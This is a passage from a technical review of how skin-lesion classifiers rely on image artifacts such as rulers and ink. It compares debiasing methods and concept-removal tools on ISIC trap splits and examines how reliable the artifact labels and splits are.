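| Selection, lesion and artifact points | 40 | 0.2 | 0.750 |

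One point on the lesion and one on the background already raise the AUC by almost 0.10, and using more than 40 points adds little. The improvement also fits the idea that the network has learned useful lesion features, since the method can only select from features the network already has.

The table doesn't quite support the team's claim that its best score, an AUC of 0.750, comes from marking the artifacts themselves. With 40 points and α = 0.4, artifact points and background points both give an AUC of 0.733. The score reaches 0.750 only when α is lowered to 0.2, which gives the negative points more weight. The team reports no result for background points at that setting and doesn't explain how it chose 0.2. With only two points, artifact points do slightly better than background points at the same α (0.696 against 0.682).

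Tent and T3A adapt a classifier to its test images without human help. Tent adjusts some of the classifier's weights to make its predictions more confident, and T3A updates its representation of each diagnosis. Both work best with large batches of similar images, but Bissoto and colleagues gave them one image at a time, as a clinic might. Tent's results varied widely, with a margin of 0.145. The comparison fairly tests what would work in that setting, but it is uneven as a comparison of algorithms because NoiseCrop and test-time selection receive human information about where the lesion is.

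Test-time selection with 40 points did better than NoiseCrop at every bias factor the team tried. They suggest that NoiseCrop's random colours disturb the network, whereas muting features leaves the image unchanged. For the experiment with lesion and background, the team sampled points at random using lesion outlines, so the points only simulate what a doctor would mark.

The method can't handle every artifact. Bissoto and colleagues marked dark corners, rulers, ink and patches, but found hair, gel bubbles and gel borders hard to describe with a few points. In their 2023 slides, they also ask how the method could deal with a bias spread evenly over the image, such as the colours of a particular camera, since no point on the image would be free of it.

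### Thirteen methods on the 2020 splits

Wu and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They ran their own method, DISC ("discover and cure"), and twelve others on the 2020 splits, repeating each experiment three times.

| Method | Main idea | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimise the average error | 0.364 |
| Standard training with augmentation | Also train on randomly altered copies of the images | 0.389 |
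| Upweighting | Give images from small groups more weight | 0.392 |
| IRM | Find features for which one final classifier works best in every environment | 0.455 |
| IB-IRM | The same, with a limit on how much information the features carry | 0.386 |
| V-REx | Penalise differences in error between environments | 0.245 |
| CORAL | Make the features statistically similar across environments | 0.379 |
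| Fish | Favour changes that help in several environments at once | 0.420 |
| GroupDRO | Minimise the error in the worst environment | 0.364 |
| JTT | Train again with more weight on images the first network got wrong | 0.338 |
| DM-ADA | Blend images from different environments | 0.358 |
| LISA | Blend images that share a diagnosis or an environment | 0.380 |
| DISC | Blend pictures of suspected spurious features into the training images | 0.551 |

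DISC is the only method with an AUC above 0.5, and IRM comes second at 0.455. V-REx has by far the lowest, at 0.245. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of 0.755, so the V-REx networks separated the two diagnoses better than any others in the table, but in the wrong order.

Wu and colleagues attribute JTT's failure to the rarity of images that break the artifact pattern, because the method depends on its first network making mistakes on such images. They say LISA fails because blending two images with the same diagnosis can strengthen the spurious correlations, since both images are likely to have the artifacts that usually accompany that diagnosis.

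DISC doesn't use the artifact labels. It starts with a bank of pictures of simple visual concepts, such as "stripes" or "redness", made by an image generator. For skin lesions, Wu and colleagues used only colours and textures. Training then works as follows:

1. A network with standard training sorts the images of each diagnosis into three clusters of similar images. Combining one cluster from each diagnosis gives an environment.
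2. For each concept, DISC calculates how strongly the errors in each environment would push the network to associate the concept with a diagnosis. A concept whose push varies a lot between environments counts as spurious.
3. DISC blends pictures of the spurious concepts into training images of the other diagnosis, so that the concept no longer points to one diagnosis.
4. It repeats the second and third steps throughout training, because the network may pick up new spurious correlations as it gives up old ones.

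The score in the second step is a variance over environments:

$$S_i = \operatorname{Var}_j\left[(v_i \cdot M_j^{\top})_{y}\right]$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the direction in the network's features that corresponds to concept *i*. *M<sub>j</sub>* is the gradient of the average error in environment *j* with respect to the weights of the final layer, and *y* is the diagnosis most strongly associated with the concept. The blended image in the third step is λ times the training image plus (1 − λ) times the concept picture. DISC draws λ at random between 0 and 1, with an average of one half, and labels the blended image with the original diagnosis.

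For example, if stripes push the network strongly towards melanoma in one environment but hardly at all in another, DISC blends stripes into benign images. Wu and colleagues found that stripes were among the highest-scoring concepts, and they relate this to rulers.

To find out which parts of the method matter, they also tested three simpler versions:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Blend in randomly chosen concepts | 0.493 |
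| Choose the concepts once, before training | 0.471 |
| Give more weight to images without the spurious concepts, with no blending | 0.359 |
| Full DISC | 0.551 |

Blending in randomly chosen concepts already achieves about two-thirds of the gain over standard training, so the blending itself matters more than identifying the right concepts. It may work because a layer of texture makes artifacts harder to recognise. Since 0.493 is chance level, random blending may also have only damaged the network, as with Learning Not to Learn. The full method scores above chance, so damage can't fully explain its gain.

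DISC improved ResNet-50 a great deal, but the resulting AUC of 0.551 is still low. It is only 0.025 higher than the 0.526 that Bissoto and colleagues reported for an Inception-v4 with standard training on the 2020 splits.

It is also unclear how Wu and colleagues divided the images. They list 154 for validation and 618 for testing, which add up to 772, the size of the test part of the first 2020 split. This suggests that they set aside a fifth of the trap test images for validation. If so, they chose between versions of each network using images in which the correlations were already reversed, which would have given every method in the table some advance information about the test. But 154 and 618 are also the estimated numbers of malignant and benign images in that test part, so Wu and colleagues may have listed those counts under the wrong headings.

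### Why GroupDRO helped in one study and not the other

GroupDRO raised ResNet-50 from 0.58 to 0.68 in the 2022 study but left it at 0.364 in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. They see this as another example of a known pattern, that GroupDRO rarely improves on standard training outside artificial datasets. The details of the two experiments suggest a more specific explanation.

The most important difference is probably how the two studies defined environments. Bissoto and colleagues used every combination of the seven artifacts with the diagnosis. Wu and colleagues used only the presence of hair for all methods that need to know the environments, as they mention in an appendix.

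GroupDRO does little to stop a classifier from relying on rulers if the environments are defined by hair. Suppose that, within each diagnosis, rulers are equally common in images with and without hair. The rule "ruler means malignant" then misclassifies about 28% of the images in both environments, so neither has a notably higher error rate. Separating each environment by diagnosis as well changes little. The rule is wrong for 31% of the benign images and 19% of the malignant ones, so its worst error rate is about the same as the 30% of the lesion classifier in the earlier example. The rule does much worse than that only if the environments also separate images with rulers from those without.

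The same applies to the other methods in the comparison that depend on environments, such as IRM, V-REx and CORAL. They got their low scores with labels for only one of the seven artifacts, so the scores aren't evidence of how well the methods could do with labels for all seven, which were available for these images.

The amount of data may also matter. The 2022 study had 12,360 training images, or at most about 137 per environment on average. Dividing the 1,826 images that Wu and colleagues used into 90 environments would leave an average of about 20, with only one or two in many of them. A large network can memorise so few images, which lowers its error in the worst environment even if it has learned nothing that works on new lesions. Better environments might therefore have helped less on the smaller set than they did in 2022.

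GroupDRO is also sensitive to its settings. Bissoto and colleagues tried twelve combinations of learning rate and weight decay, which discourages a network from memorising images. They then tuned a further setting that makes GroupDRO emphasise small environments more. When they chose the settings using information from the test, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77. So even with good environments, the choice of settings can change the AUC by 0.09, almost as much as the method itself adds. Wu and colleagues list detailed settings for DISC, including a very low weight decay, but none specifically for GroupDRO.

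Finally, the stronger reversal for rulers and ink makes the 2020 splits a harder test for any method. Neither paper reports results for GroupDRO on the 2020 splits with environments based on all seven artifacts. Those results would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of environments.

### The latest results

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports the newest score on the 2020 splits. Like DISC, its method needs no artifact labels, but it generates new training images instead of blending textures into existing ones.

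SAGE first uses a general-purpose image network to group the training images of each diagnosis by similarity. Images with the same artifacts should often end up in the same group. SAGE then adapts an image generator to produce new examples of each group, creating the most images for the smallest groups, and trains a classifier on the real and generated images. Finally, it freezes the classifier's features and retrains only the final layer on a second generated set with the same number of images in every group.

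The retraining step assumes that a network can learn good lesion features even when its final decision depends on artifacts, an idea that NoiseCrop supports. If the network has learned these features, a better-balanced final layer may be enough to use them.

Using ResNet-50 and the data splits from DISC, Luo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.578 ± 0.033 for SAGE, compared with 0.551 ± 0.023 for DISC. They copied the DISC result from the earlier paper, and the difference of 0.027 is too small to establish that SAGE is better. They tested SAGE's parts separately only on everyday photographs, so we don't know whether the new images or the retraining accounts for any improvement on skin lesions. Generated images are a particular risk here because networks trained to imitate ISIC images have produced images in which dark frames are even more strongly linked to malignancy than in the real ones.

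Neither SAGE nor DISC has beaten the simplest remedy on these splits, ResNet-18 with average backgrounds, which scored 0.624 in 2020. The comparison is rough because that approach used a different network and had the advantage of being given the lesion's location in both training and testing. But on both generations of trap splits, the highest-scoring methods tuned without test information use the lesion's location. On the larger splits, the best of these is still test-time selection, at 0.750.

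Some recent papers report high scores on "ISIC" without using the trap splits. These scores can't be compared with those on the trap splits, even though the data has the same name and the measure is often the same. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses a set like the one described earlier, in which only benign images have coloured patches, and adds artificial patches to some malignant images for validation. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) follows the evaluation rules of GEORGE, an earlier method.

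## Can the labels test tools that look inside a classifier?

The artifact labels can show whether a tool has found a network's ruler feature, but not whether removing that feature restores the right diagnosis. A low trap score means that a classifier relies on something misleading, but does not identify what. Some tools are meant to find the misleading feature in the network's internal numbers, or to remove it. These tools are hard to test because usually nobody knows which features a network has learned. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, note that tests with a known answer have so far relied on artificial signals planted in the images. The hand-made labels provide known answers for real artifacts. If a tool has correctly identified a network's ruler feature, that feature should respond to the images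 in which a person saw a ruler.

### Concept vectors and removal by projection

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the diagnosis from that list. We can treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept vector is a direction in this space that corresponds to a feature. For example, images with a ruler lie further along the concept vector for rulers than images without one.

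The simplest way to find such a direction is the difference of means, which is the average representation of images with rulers minus the average representation of images without them. Another way is to train a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The concept vector is then the direction at right angles to that boundary.

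If *v* is a concept vector of length 1 and *h* is an image's representation, *v* · *h* measures how far the image lies along the direction. To remove the concept, we subtract that part:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose a classifier has only two internal numbers. A ruler adds 1 to the first, and a malignant lesion adds 4 to the second. The classifier predicts melanoma if the second number is above 2. The ideal ruler vector is (1, 0), and removing it sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

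The difference of means gives another vector if we use the training images of the first trap split, where 40% of the images with rulers are malignant, compared with 7% of those without. The two averages are (1, 1.59) and (0, 0.26), so their difference is (1, 1.33), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. This vector is meant to represent rulers, but it points more towards malignancy.

| Image | Representation | After removing (1, 0) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
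|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma with ruler | (1, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1.28, 0.96) |
| Melanoma, no ruler | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (−1.92, 1.44) |
| Benign with ruler | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Benign, no ruler | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Removing (0.6, 0.8) makes the classifier miss both melanomas, including the one without a ruler. An SVM would avoid this mistake in this example, because the boundary with the widest margin between images with and without rulers is perpendicular to (1, 0).

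When used to detect rulers, the bad vector, (0.6, 0.8), has an AUC of 0.96 on the training images, where rulers and malignancy go together, but only 0.40 on the test images, where they do not. The ideal vector has an AUC of 1 on both. A trap split can therefore reveal a concept vector that mixes an artifact with the diagnosis, just as it can reveal a classifier that does so.

### Did DISC discover the artifacts?

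DISC, the method that blends pictures of suspected spurious concepts into training images, also produces a list of those concepts. Wu and colleagues checked this list against the artifact labels.

DISC's candidate concepts for skin lesions were 53 textures and 5 colours, with none for rulers, ink or gel. Each concept vector came from a linear SVM trained to separate 150 generated pictures of the concept from 150 pictures of other concepts. Summed over training, DISC's variance score for unstable concepts was highest for "dotted" (0.056), "stripes" (0.032) and "stained" (0.030). Wu and colleagues matched these to gel bubbles, rulers and ink, which they describe as among the top spurious attributes.

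They measured how spurious an artifact is with Cramér's V, which for two yes-or-no variables is the absolute value of phi. They report it only for the three matched artifacts, but the values for the others can be taken from the correlations listed earlier for the first trap split.

| Artifact | Correlation with diagnosis in training, ignoring sign | Matched concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 0.41 | "stripes" |
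| Dark corners | 0.30 | – |
| Hair | 0.26 | – |
| Ink | 0.21 | "stained" |
| Gel bubbles | 0.18 | "dotted" |
| Gel border | 0.12 | – |
| Patches | 0.11 | – |

The matched artifacts rank first, fourth and fifth out of seven, which adds up to 10. Three artifacts picked at random would have a total of 10 or less 31% of the time (11 of the 35 possible choices). The order doesn't match either, since "dotted" was the most unstable concept but gel bubbles have the weakest correlation of the three. This is not decisive, because a network may rely more on an artifact that is easy to detect than on one with a stronger correlation.

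The matching is a bigger weakness. Wu and colleagues say that rulers and "stripes" have a large "feature-level similarity", but give no figure for it. With 58 concepts to choose from, it is easy to find a resemblance afterwards. "Stripes" could also describe hairs, and "bubbly", which was on the list, seems a more obvious match for gel bubbles than "dotted". The concepts could even describe the lesion, since doctors look for streaks and small round globules, which are also striped and dotted. If DISC had found those, it would have trained the network to ignore medical evidence.

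Wu and colleagues have some evidence that one concept can stand in for another missing from the list. For a set of cat and dog photographs, they deleted "sofa" and "bed", both linked to cats, from the list, and "bedrooms" appeared among the top three concepts. For the Waterbirds images, "canopy" and "plant" appeared after they deleted "bamboo" and "forest". These results make it plausible that "stripes" could stand in for rulers, but they don't show that it did.

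They also found that the instability of the three skin concepts fell almost to zero during DISC's training, while it rose and stayed high with standard training. But DISC blends in pictures of its most unstable concepts, so we would expect their instability to fall whatever "stripes" stands for.

A more direct test would be to rank the skin images by how far they lie along the "stripes" vector, then use the labels to calculate how well this ranking detects rulers, hair and each of the other artifacts. The maps of streaks and globules that come with the ISIC images would allow the same test for structures in the lesion. Wu and colleagues do not report such a test.

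### Detecting and removing labelled artifacts

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran a test of this kind for SwordBench, their comparison of 16 ways to find concept vectors. They used three general-purpose image networks, DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, without training them further on skin images. Each network turns an image into 768 numbers, and a small classifier trained on the first trap split uses those numbers to make the diagnosis.

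They tested only dark corners, hair, gel bubbles and rulers, the artifacts that appear in at least 500 training images. They calculated the vectors from training images and evaluated them on the test images. Two of their measures matter most here:

- **Detection** is the AUC of a concept vector when used to tell images with the artifact from images without it.
- **Collateral damage** is the diagnostic accuracy lost when the vector is removed from images that do not contain the artifact. Ideally it is zero, since there is nothing to remove.

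The table gives averages over the four artifacts, with collateral damage in percentage points. LAT, the third method, pairs images with and without the artifact and takes the main direction of variation in the differences between them.

| Network and measure | Linear SVM | Difference of means | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, detection | 0.91 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.07 | 0.63 ± 0.14 |
| DINOv2, damage | 1.55 ± 2.26 | 9.02 ± 6.67 | 9.96 ± 5.11 |
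| CLIP, detection | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.13 | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| CLIP, damage | 4.14 ± 3.63 | 4.36 ± 8.19 | 2.70 ± 1.62 |
| SigLIP, detection | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 0.82 ± 0.10 | 0.49 ± 0.02 |
| SigLIP, damage | 1.67 ± 2.31 | 7.70 ± 10.6 | 1.27 ± 3.07 |

The SVM detects the artifacts well with all three networks. Two more flexible detectors, which are not limited to a single direction, also reached 0.91 with DINOv2. This suggests that a single direction captures most of what DINOv2 represents about these artifacts.

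With DINOv2, the difference of means detects artifacts slightly less well than the SVM and appears to do much more damage. Mixing artifacts up with the diagnosis, as in the two-number example, would explain both. The similarity between vectors supports this explanation. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, the difference-of-means vectors had an average similarity of 0.50 to their closest neighbour among the other artifacts, compared with 0.07 for the SVM vectors. Vectors would overlap like this if they shared a malignancy component or mixed up artifacts that tend to occur together.

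However, the error ranges are too wide to establish that the SVM does less damage. Each range is two standard errors across only four artifacts, which equals one standard deviation, so 9.02 ± 6.67 means the result typically varied by almost 7 points between artifacts. A 95% confidence interval based on four values would be about 1.6 times as wide, or ±10.6, and would include zero. With CLIP, the two methods also do nearly the same damage on average.

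The average damage figures also appear without signs, so 9.02 could in principle be a gain in accuracy. Gains and losses can cancel out in these averages. The method SAS has the lowest average damage with CLIP, at 1.25 ± 8.64. If all four changes had been in the same direction, an average of 1.25 could not have a margin above 2.5, so SAS must have raised accuracy for some artifacts and lowered it for others.

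Low damage alone doesn't show that a method worked. With SigLIP, LAT detects the artifacts no better than guessing, but its average damage is lower than the SVM's. Removing an irrelevant direction may cause little damage because it has little effect of any kind.

### Does removal restore the diagnosis?

To test whether removal works, we would need the same image with and without the artifact. We could then check whether removing the artifact's vector from the first version makes the classifier give the same diagnosis as it does for the second. The ISIC photographs do not come in such pairs.

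Accuracy on the test images with rulers is a poor substitute, because 529 of the 542 such images in the first trap split are benign. If a removal destroyed all evidence of malignancy and the classifier called every lesion benign, the classifier would still be right on 98% of these images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore measured repair only on everyday photographs that they had altered themselves, for example by printing a faint word across them. Their measure, steering disparity, is the share of the lost accuracy that is still missing after removal:

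$$\text{SD} = \frac{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy with the word}}$$

If the word lowers accuracy from 90% to 70% and removal brings it back to 85%, the disparity is 5/20, or 0.25. A disparity of 0 means removal restored all the lost accuracy, and 1 means it restored none.

In one test with SigLIP, adding the word "church" to pictures of goldfish lowered accuracy by 12 points. The SVM detected the word with an F1 score of 0.97, but its disparity was 0.69, meaning that more than two-thirds of the loss remained. LAT had an F1 score of only 0.54 but a disparity of 0.15. A method that detects an artifact well can therefore be poor at correcting for it, so good detection of rulers in skin images doesn't show that removing them would help.

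LAT succeeded here because it learned from pairs of photographs that differed only in the word. When Zaigrajew and colleagues put the word on different photographs from the clean ones, LAT's disparity rose to 2.2, meaning that removal more than doubled the loss. For the skin images, they had to pair photographs at random.

Researchers could make pairs of skin images by pasting rulers onto existing images, as Mikołajczyk and colleagues did, or by photographing moles before and after marking them with ink, as Winkler and colleagues did.

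### Deleting concepts from a classifier

Another approach is to remove the suspected concepts and measure the AUC on the trap test again. This avoids the problem with accuracy, because calling every lesion benign gives an AUC of only 0.5. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) did this with a concept bottleneck model, which scores an image on a list of named concepts and then makes its diagnosis from those scores alone. They asked a language model which concepts were irrelevant to the diagnosis and deleted those. For the skin images, they followed Wu and colleagues' evaluation.

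| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.393 ± 0.037 |
| Flagged concepts deleted | 0.417 ± 0.169 |
| Deleted, then retrained normally | 0.377 ± 0.059 |
| Retrained with reweighted images | 0.526 ± 0.052 |
| Retrained with concept pictures blended in | 0.186 ± 0.081 |
| Retrained with both (CBDebug) | 0.580 ± 0.116 |

Deleting the concepts hardly changed the average score, but made the results vary widely between the three runs. Normal retraining also barely changed the score. Deletion may have had little effect on the average because the remaining concepts carried the same information. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" from a classifier of bird photographs, the retrained classifier used "water" and "bamboo" instead.

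The paper's own method, CBDebug, uses the flagged concepts as a substitute for artifact labels. It gives more weight to training images in which these concepts do not fit the usual diagnosis, and blends pictures of the concepts mainly into the other images. Its average AUC is much higher than the original classifier's, but not clearly above chance, given a spread of 0.116 over three runs. Blending alone gave an AUC of 0.186, an even more inverted ranking than the original's.

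The language model judged the concepts from their names, so a higher AUC doesn't show that the flagged concepts responded to rulers or ink in the images. Showing that would require comparing the concepts' scores with the artifact labels.

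## How far can the labels and splits be trusted?

A check against the artifact labels can be no more reliable than the labels. The hand-made labels for the 2018 images are probably accurate for rulers and less so for gel. The labels for the 2019 images came from detectors and are riskier to rely on. The trap splits reverse several artifacts' correlations with the diagnosis at once and change how common each artifact is, so a low score does not show which artifact misled the classifier, or how.

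### How many hand-made labels could be wrong?

Bissoto and colleagues did not report how often two people would agree on their 2020 labels. But the measured AUC of the detectors they trained on those labels limits how many of the labels can be randomly wrong. If half of the images contain an artifact and a share *e* of its labels is wrong at random, even a perfect detector would disagree with a share *e* of the "yes" labels and a share *e* of the "no" labels, so its measured AUC could not exceed 1 − *e*.

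Rulers and gel bubbles each appear in about half of the 2,594 images, so the formula applies to both. The ruler detector's AUC of 0.982 means at most about 2% of the ruler labels are random errors. For gel bubbles, with an AUC of 0.853, the limit is about 15%. The true error rates may be much lower, since the detectors' own mistakes surely account for some of the lost AUC.

These limits also give a rough idea of the missing agreement figure. If a second person made equally many mistakes, independently of the first, Cohen's kappa would be

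$$\kappa = (1-2e)^2$$

This is at least 0.93 for rulers and 0.50 for gel bubbles. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues measured 0.98 and 0.76 on their own images, consistent with these lower bounds.

The argument covers only random mistakes. If the person who labelled the images always missed a single ruler tick at the edge, a detector would learn to miss it too, and its AUC would not drop. Only a second person labelling from a written rule could reveal this consistent error.

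Random errors at these rates would not eliminate the reversed correlations in the 2020 trap splits. In the test part of the first split, the correlation between gel bubbles and malignancy, measured from the labels, is 0.47. If 15% of the labels were wrong, the true correlation would be about 0.33, which is still a clear reversal.

### What the labels leave out

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish one faint tick from a ruler across the whole image. Bissoto and colleagues partly filled this gap in their 2023 work on test-time selection by marking the positions of four of the artifacts in the trap test images. In the doctoral thesis *Avaliação e mitigação de vieses em análise de lesões de pele*, Bissoto reports that over 10,000 of the 2019 images have marked positions. Each mark is only a few points, which don't record the artifact's size or style, and the other three artifacts have no marked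 positions.

The labels also cover only the artifacts that someone thought to look for. Wegley and colleagues describe large differences in colour and lighting among the 2019 images, caused by the light source, the camera settings and later processing. Some images are oversaturated and others underexposed, but none of the seven labels records this. *OASIS* (2026), a simulator that produces skin images with and without a given artifact, includes calibration charts, which also have no label.

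A solver can't be set to reverse the correlation between a feature and the diagnosis if the feature has no label. If the feature tends to occur with rulers, its correlation may reverse along with theirs. Otherwise the correlation may stay as it was, and the test will not penalize a classifier for relying on that feature.

### Labels made by detectors

Bissoto and colleagues inferred the labels for the 2019 images with detectors trained on the ISIC 2018 subset. Such detectors did worse on the Atlas, where the AUC for rulers fell to 0.703. The 2019 collection, which combines several datasets, probably resembles the detectors' training images more than the Atlas does, so performance should drop less on the 2019 images. The 2022 paper describes the inferred labels as noisy but doesn't report their accuracy.

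Rarer artifacts make the problem worse. About 49% of the hand-labelled images contain a ruler and 17% contain ink. In the 2019 collection, the two later counts put rulers at 14% and 20%, and Wegley and colleagues found ink in only 2.5%. Suppose an ink detector finds 95% of the inked images and wrongly reports ink in 5% of the others. On the hand-labelled images, 80% of its "ink" labels would be right. On the 2019 images, only 33% of the same detector's "ink" labels would be right, because a much smaller share of the images contain ink.

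An invented example shows how such errors affect the environments that GroupDRO uses. The collection has 200 malignant images, 60 with a ruler, and 800 benign images, 80 with a ruler. The detector finds 80% of the rulers and wrongly reports a ruler in 10% of the images without one.

| Environment, by inferred label | Images | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 62 | 48 | 14 |
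| Malignant, no ruler | 138 | 126 | 12 |
| Benign, ruler | 136 | 64 | 72 |
| Benign, no ruler | 664 | 648 | 16 |

Although 89% of the labels are right, more than half of the images in the "benign, ruler" environment have no ruler. A classifier that follows the rule "ruler means malignant" should get every image in that environment wrong, but it gets only 47% wrong, so the environment provides much weaker evidence against the rule than it should. GroupDRO would still reject the rule, because the rule fails on 91% of the "malignant, no ruler" images.

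The measured correlation also shrinks. If *s* is the share of rulers that the detector finds, *p* the share of images without a ruler that it labels correctly, *q* the true share of images with a ruler and *q′* the share it labels as having one, then

$$\phi_{\text{labels}} = \phi_{\text{true}}\,(s+p-1)\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{q'(1-q')}}$$

In the example, phi falls from 0.23 to 0.14.

Errors accumulate across the seven artifact labels. If each label is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right for only 48% of the images, and the other 52% go into the wrong environment.

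The formula assumes that the detector has the same error rates for both diagnoses. If it doesn't, the labels can show a correlation that isn't in the images. Suppose no image in the example had a ruler, but the detector reported one in 15% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, perhaps because it mistakes dark streaks for ruler ticks. The labels would then have a phi of 0.16 with diagnosis.

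When a solver sorts images by inferred labels, the errors in those labels carry over into the splits. If it sent all 136 "benign, ruler" images in the example to the test set, only 64 of them would actually contain rulers. The correlations listed for the 2022 splits are based on the inferred labels, so the true reversals are probably weaker.

Still, the inferred labels can't be mostly noise. Sorting by random labels would produce a random split, but according to Bissoto's thesis, models that commonly exceeded an AUC of 0.90 on random splits reached only 0.58 on the trap splits. The labels must therefore correlate with something the networks use, whether that is the artifacts or traces of the clinics where the artifacts are common. With Wegley and colleagues' masks, researchers can now check the labels image by image, at least for ink and dark corners.

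### Empty cells and changed frequencies

The 2020 splits use hand-made labels, so they avoid this problem, but the sorting causes other difficulties. The table uses the counts for the first split from Zaigrajew and colleagues.

| Artifact | Share of training images | Share of test images | Malignant test images with it, of about 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 33% | 45% | 10 |
| Hair | 65% | 42% | 116 |
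| Gel border | 15% | 51% | 0 |
| Gel bubbles | 54% | 38% | 129 |
| Ruler | 41% | 70% | 13 |
| Ink | 7% | 42% | 0 |
| Patches | 6% | 10% | 0 |

No malignant test image has ink, a gel border or a patch. The split can therefore show whether ink causes false alarms on benign lesions, but not whether a classifier misses melanomas that a doctor has marked with a pen, which is one of the mistakes that matter most to a patient. Only 13 malignant test images have rulers, too few for a useful estimate. If a classifier recognised 10 of the 13, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 95%.

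The sorting also makes some artifacts far more common in the test set than in the training set. Ink appears in 7% of training images and 42% of test images, and gel borders appear in 15% and 51%. To make ink a sign of benign lesions in the test set, the solver has to put inked benign images there. Because four out of five images are benign, this raises the share of test images with ink.

A classifier can score lower on the trap test without having learned any link between ink and melanoma. Suppose its scores for malignant and benign lesions follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Suppose also that ink raises any lesion's score by one standard deviation because dark marks look a little like dark lesions. This would do limited harm if ink were equally common in both diagnoses. In the trap test, however, 52% of the benign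 images and none of the malignant ones have ink, so the AUC falls to 0.74.

In their 2020 slides, Bissoto and colleagues write that "models that ignore artifacts should be unaffected" by the trap. That holds only for a classifier whose scores don't change when an artifact appears. An artifact can change the scores of a classifier that never learned to use it as a clue, by covering part of the lesion or by being unfamiliar. So a low trap score is good evidence that artifacts disturb a classifier, but weaker evidence that it learned to use them as clues. The scores far below 0.5 are harder to explain without learned clues, because a disturbance of this size only reduces the classifier's advantage over chance.

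### Artifacts that reverse together

In the first split, rulers, gel borders, ink and dark corners are all associated with malignant lesions in training and with benign ones in testing. These artifacts also often appear together. Of the 618 benign test images, 529 have a ruler and 397 have a gel border, so at least 529 + 397 − 618 = 308 have both. That is 78% of the benign test images with a gel border. By the same calculation, at least 233 of the 322 benign test images with ink (72%) also have a ruler.

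If a classifier gives high scores to images that contain a ruler, a gel border and ink, any one of these artifacts or a combination of them could be the reason. The test AUC can't separate their effects because it is a single number.

Bissoto and colleagues have some evidence that points to rulers in particular. In 2022 they applied ScoreCAM, which colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to malignant images from the strongest trap test. In numerous cases, a network with standard training focused on a ruler, while one trained with GroupDRO often focused on the lesion and classified the image correctly. The opposite happened considerably less often. They say they cherry-picked the published examples, and they give no counts.

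Reversing several artifacts together can be justified, because many weak correlations may add up to a strong bias that testing one artifact at a time would miss. But the two kinds of test measure different things, and the images would allow both. The ruler counts showed that a solver could reverse rulers completely if it had nothing else to reverse. A useful single-artifact test would keep the other six artifacts about equally common in both diagnoses, as far as the images permit.

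### Five splits at one level of bias

Zaigrajew and colleagues examined the 2020 splits before using them in SwordBench and reported three problems:

- The validation images are also in the training set.
- The five splits share many of their images.
- All five are about equally biased, although their creators had claimed a different level of bias for each.

A user who downloads the files, trains a network on all 1,822 training images of the first split and then validates it on the split's 259 validation images is testing it on images it has already seen.

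Some overlap between the splits is unavoidable. Five separate test sets of 772 images would require 3,860 images, and the collection has 2,594. Two random test sets of this size would share about 230 images, or 30%. Trap splits share more, because the solver looks for the same kinds of image each time. Suppose a second split sent the same number of images to testing from each of the four ruler cells (malignant or benign, with or without a ruler) but chose them at random within each cell. The two test sets would then share about

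$$\frac{13^2}{308}+\frac{141^2}{212}+\frac{529^2}{975}+\frac{89^2}{1099}\approx 389$$

images, or 50%. Sorting by the other artifacts as well would probably raise this further.

Overlap makes the average over five splits less certain than it looks. If the results of any two splits have correlation *r*, the standard error of the average is √(1 + 4*r*) times what it would be for independent splits. With *r* = 0.5, that is 1.7 times as large. Small differences between methods on these splits, such as the 0.019 between the average scores of Inception-v4 and ResNet-152 in 2020, are therefore weak evidence that one method is better. Comparing two methods split by split is safer, because both are then tested on the same images.

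In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues averaged ten runs with different training and validation images, but they don't mention changing the test images. In 2023, they averaged five runs and drew new training, validation and test images for each.

The third finding rests on a misunderstanding. The five splits are indeed about equally biased, but the 2020 paper never claims that they differ in bias. It says only that the same five splits are used in all experiments, and it reports one average for each network. Wu and colleagues also treated the splits as repeats and averaged over them. Inception-v4 had an average AUC of 0.526 with a margin of 0.018 on these splits, compared with 0.863 on random splits. Its scores would have varied far more if the five splits had ranged from mild to extreme.

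Bissoto and colleagues introduced the adjustable bias factor in 2022 for the 2019 images and described it as a change to the earlier procedure. Zaigrajew and colleagues may have wrongly assumed that the earlier files also used this later design. Readers of Bissoto's thesis could make the same mistake, because its summary presents controllable bias levels as part of trap sets in general.

### The unexplained eighth column

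Zaigrajew and colleagues count the "vasc" column as an artifact and write that the creators labelled eight artifacts by hand. The creators' papers list seven, as do Wu and colleagues, whose repository supplied the files.

The "vasc" column most likely marks visible blood vessels. It can't mean vascular lesions, a diagnosis in the 2019 collection, because 494 images in the ISIC 2018 subset are marked "vasc" and that subset contains only melanomas, nevi and seborrheic keratoses. The name also doesn't match any of the five structures for which the ISIC images have maps. *OASIS* includes blood vessels among the five artifacts it simulates, but this doesn't show what the column's creators meant.

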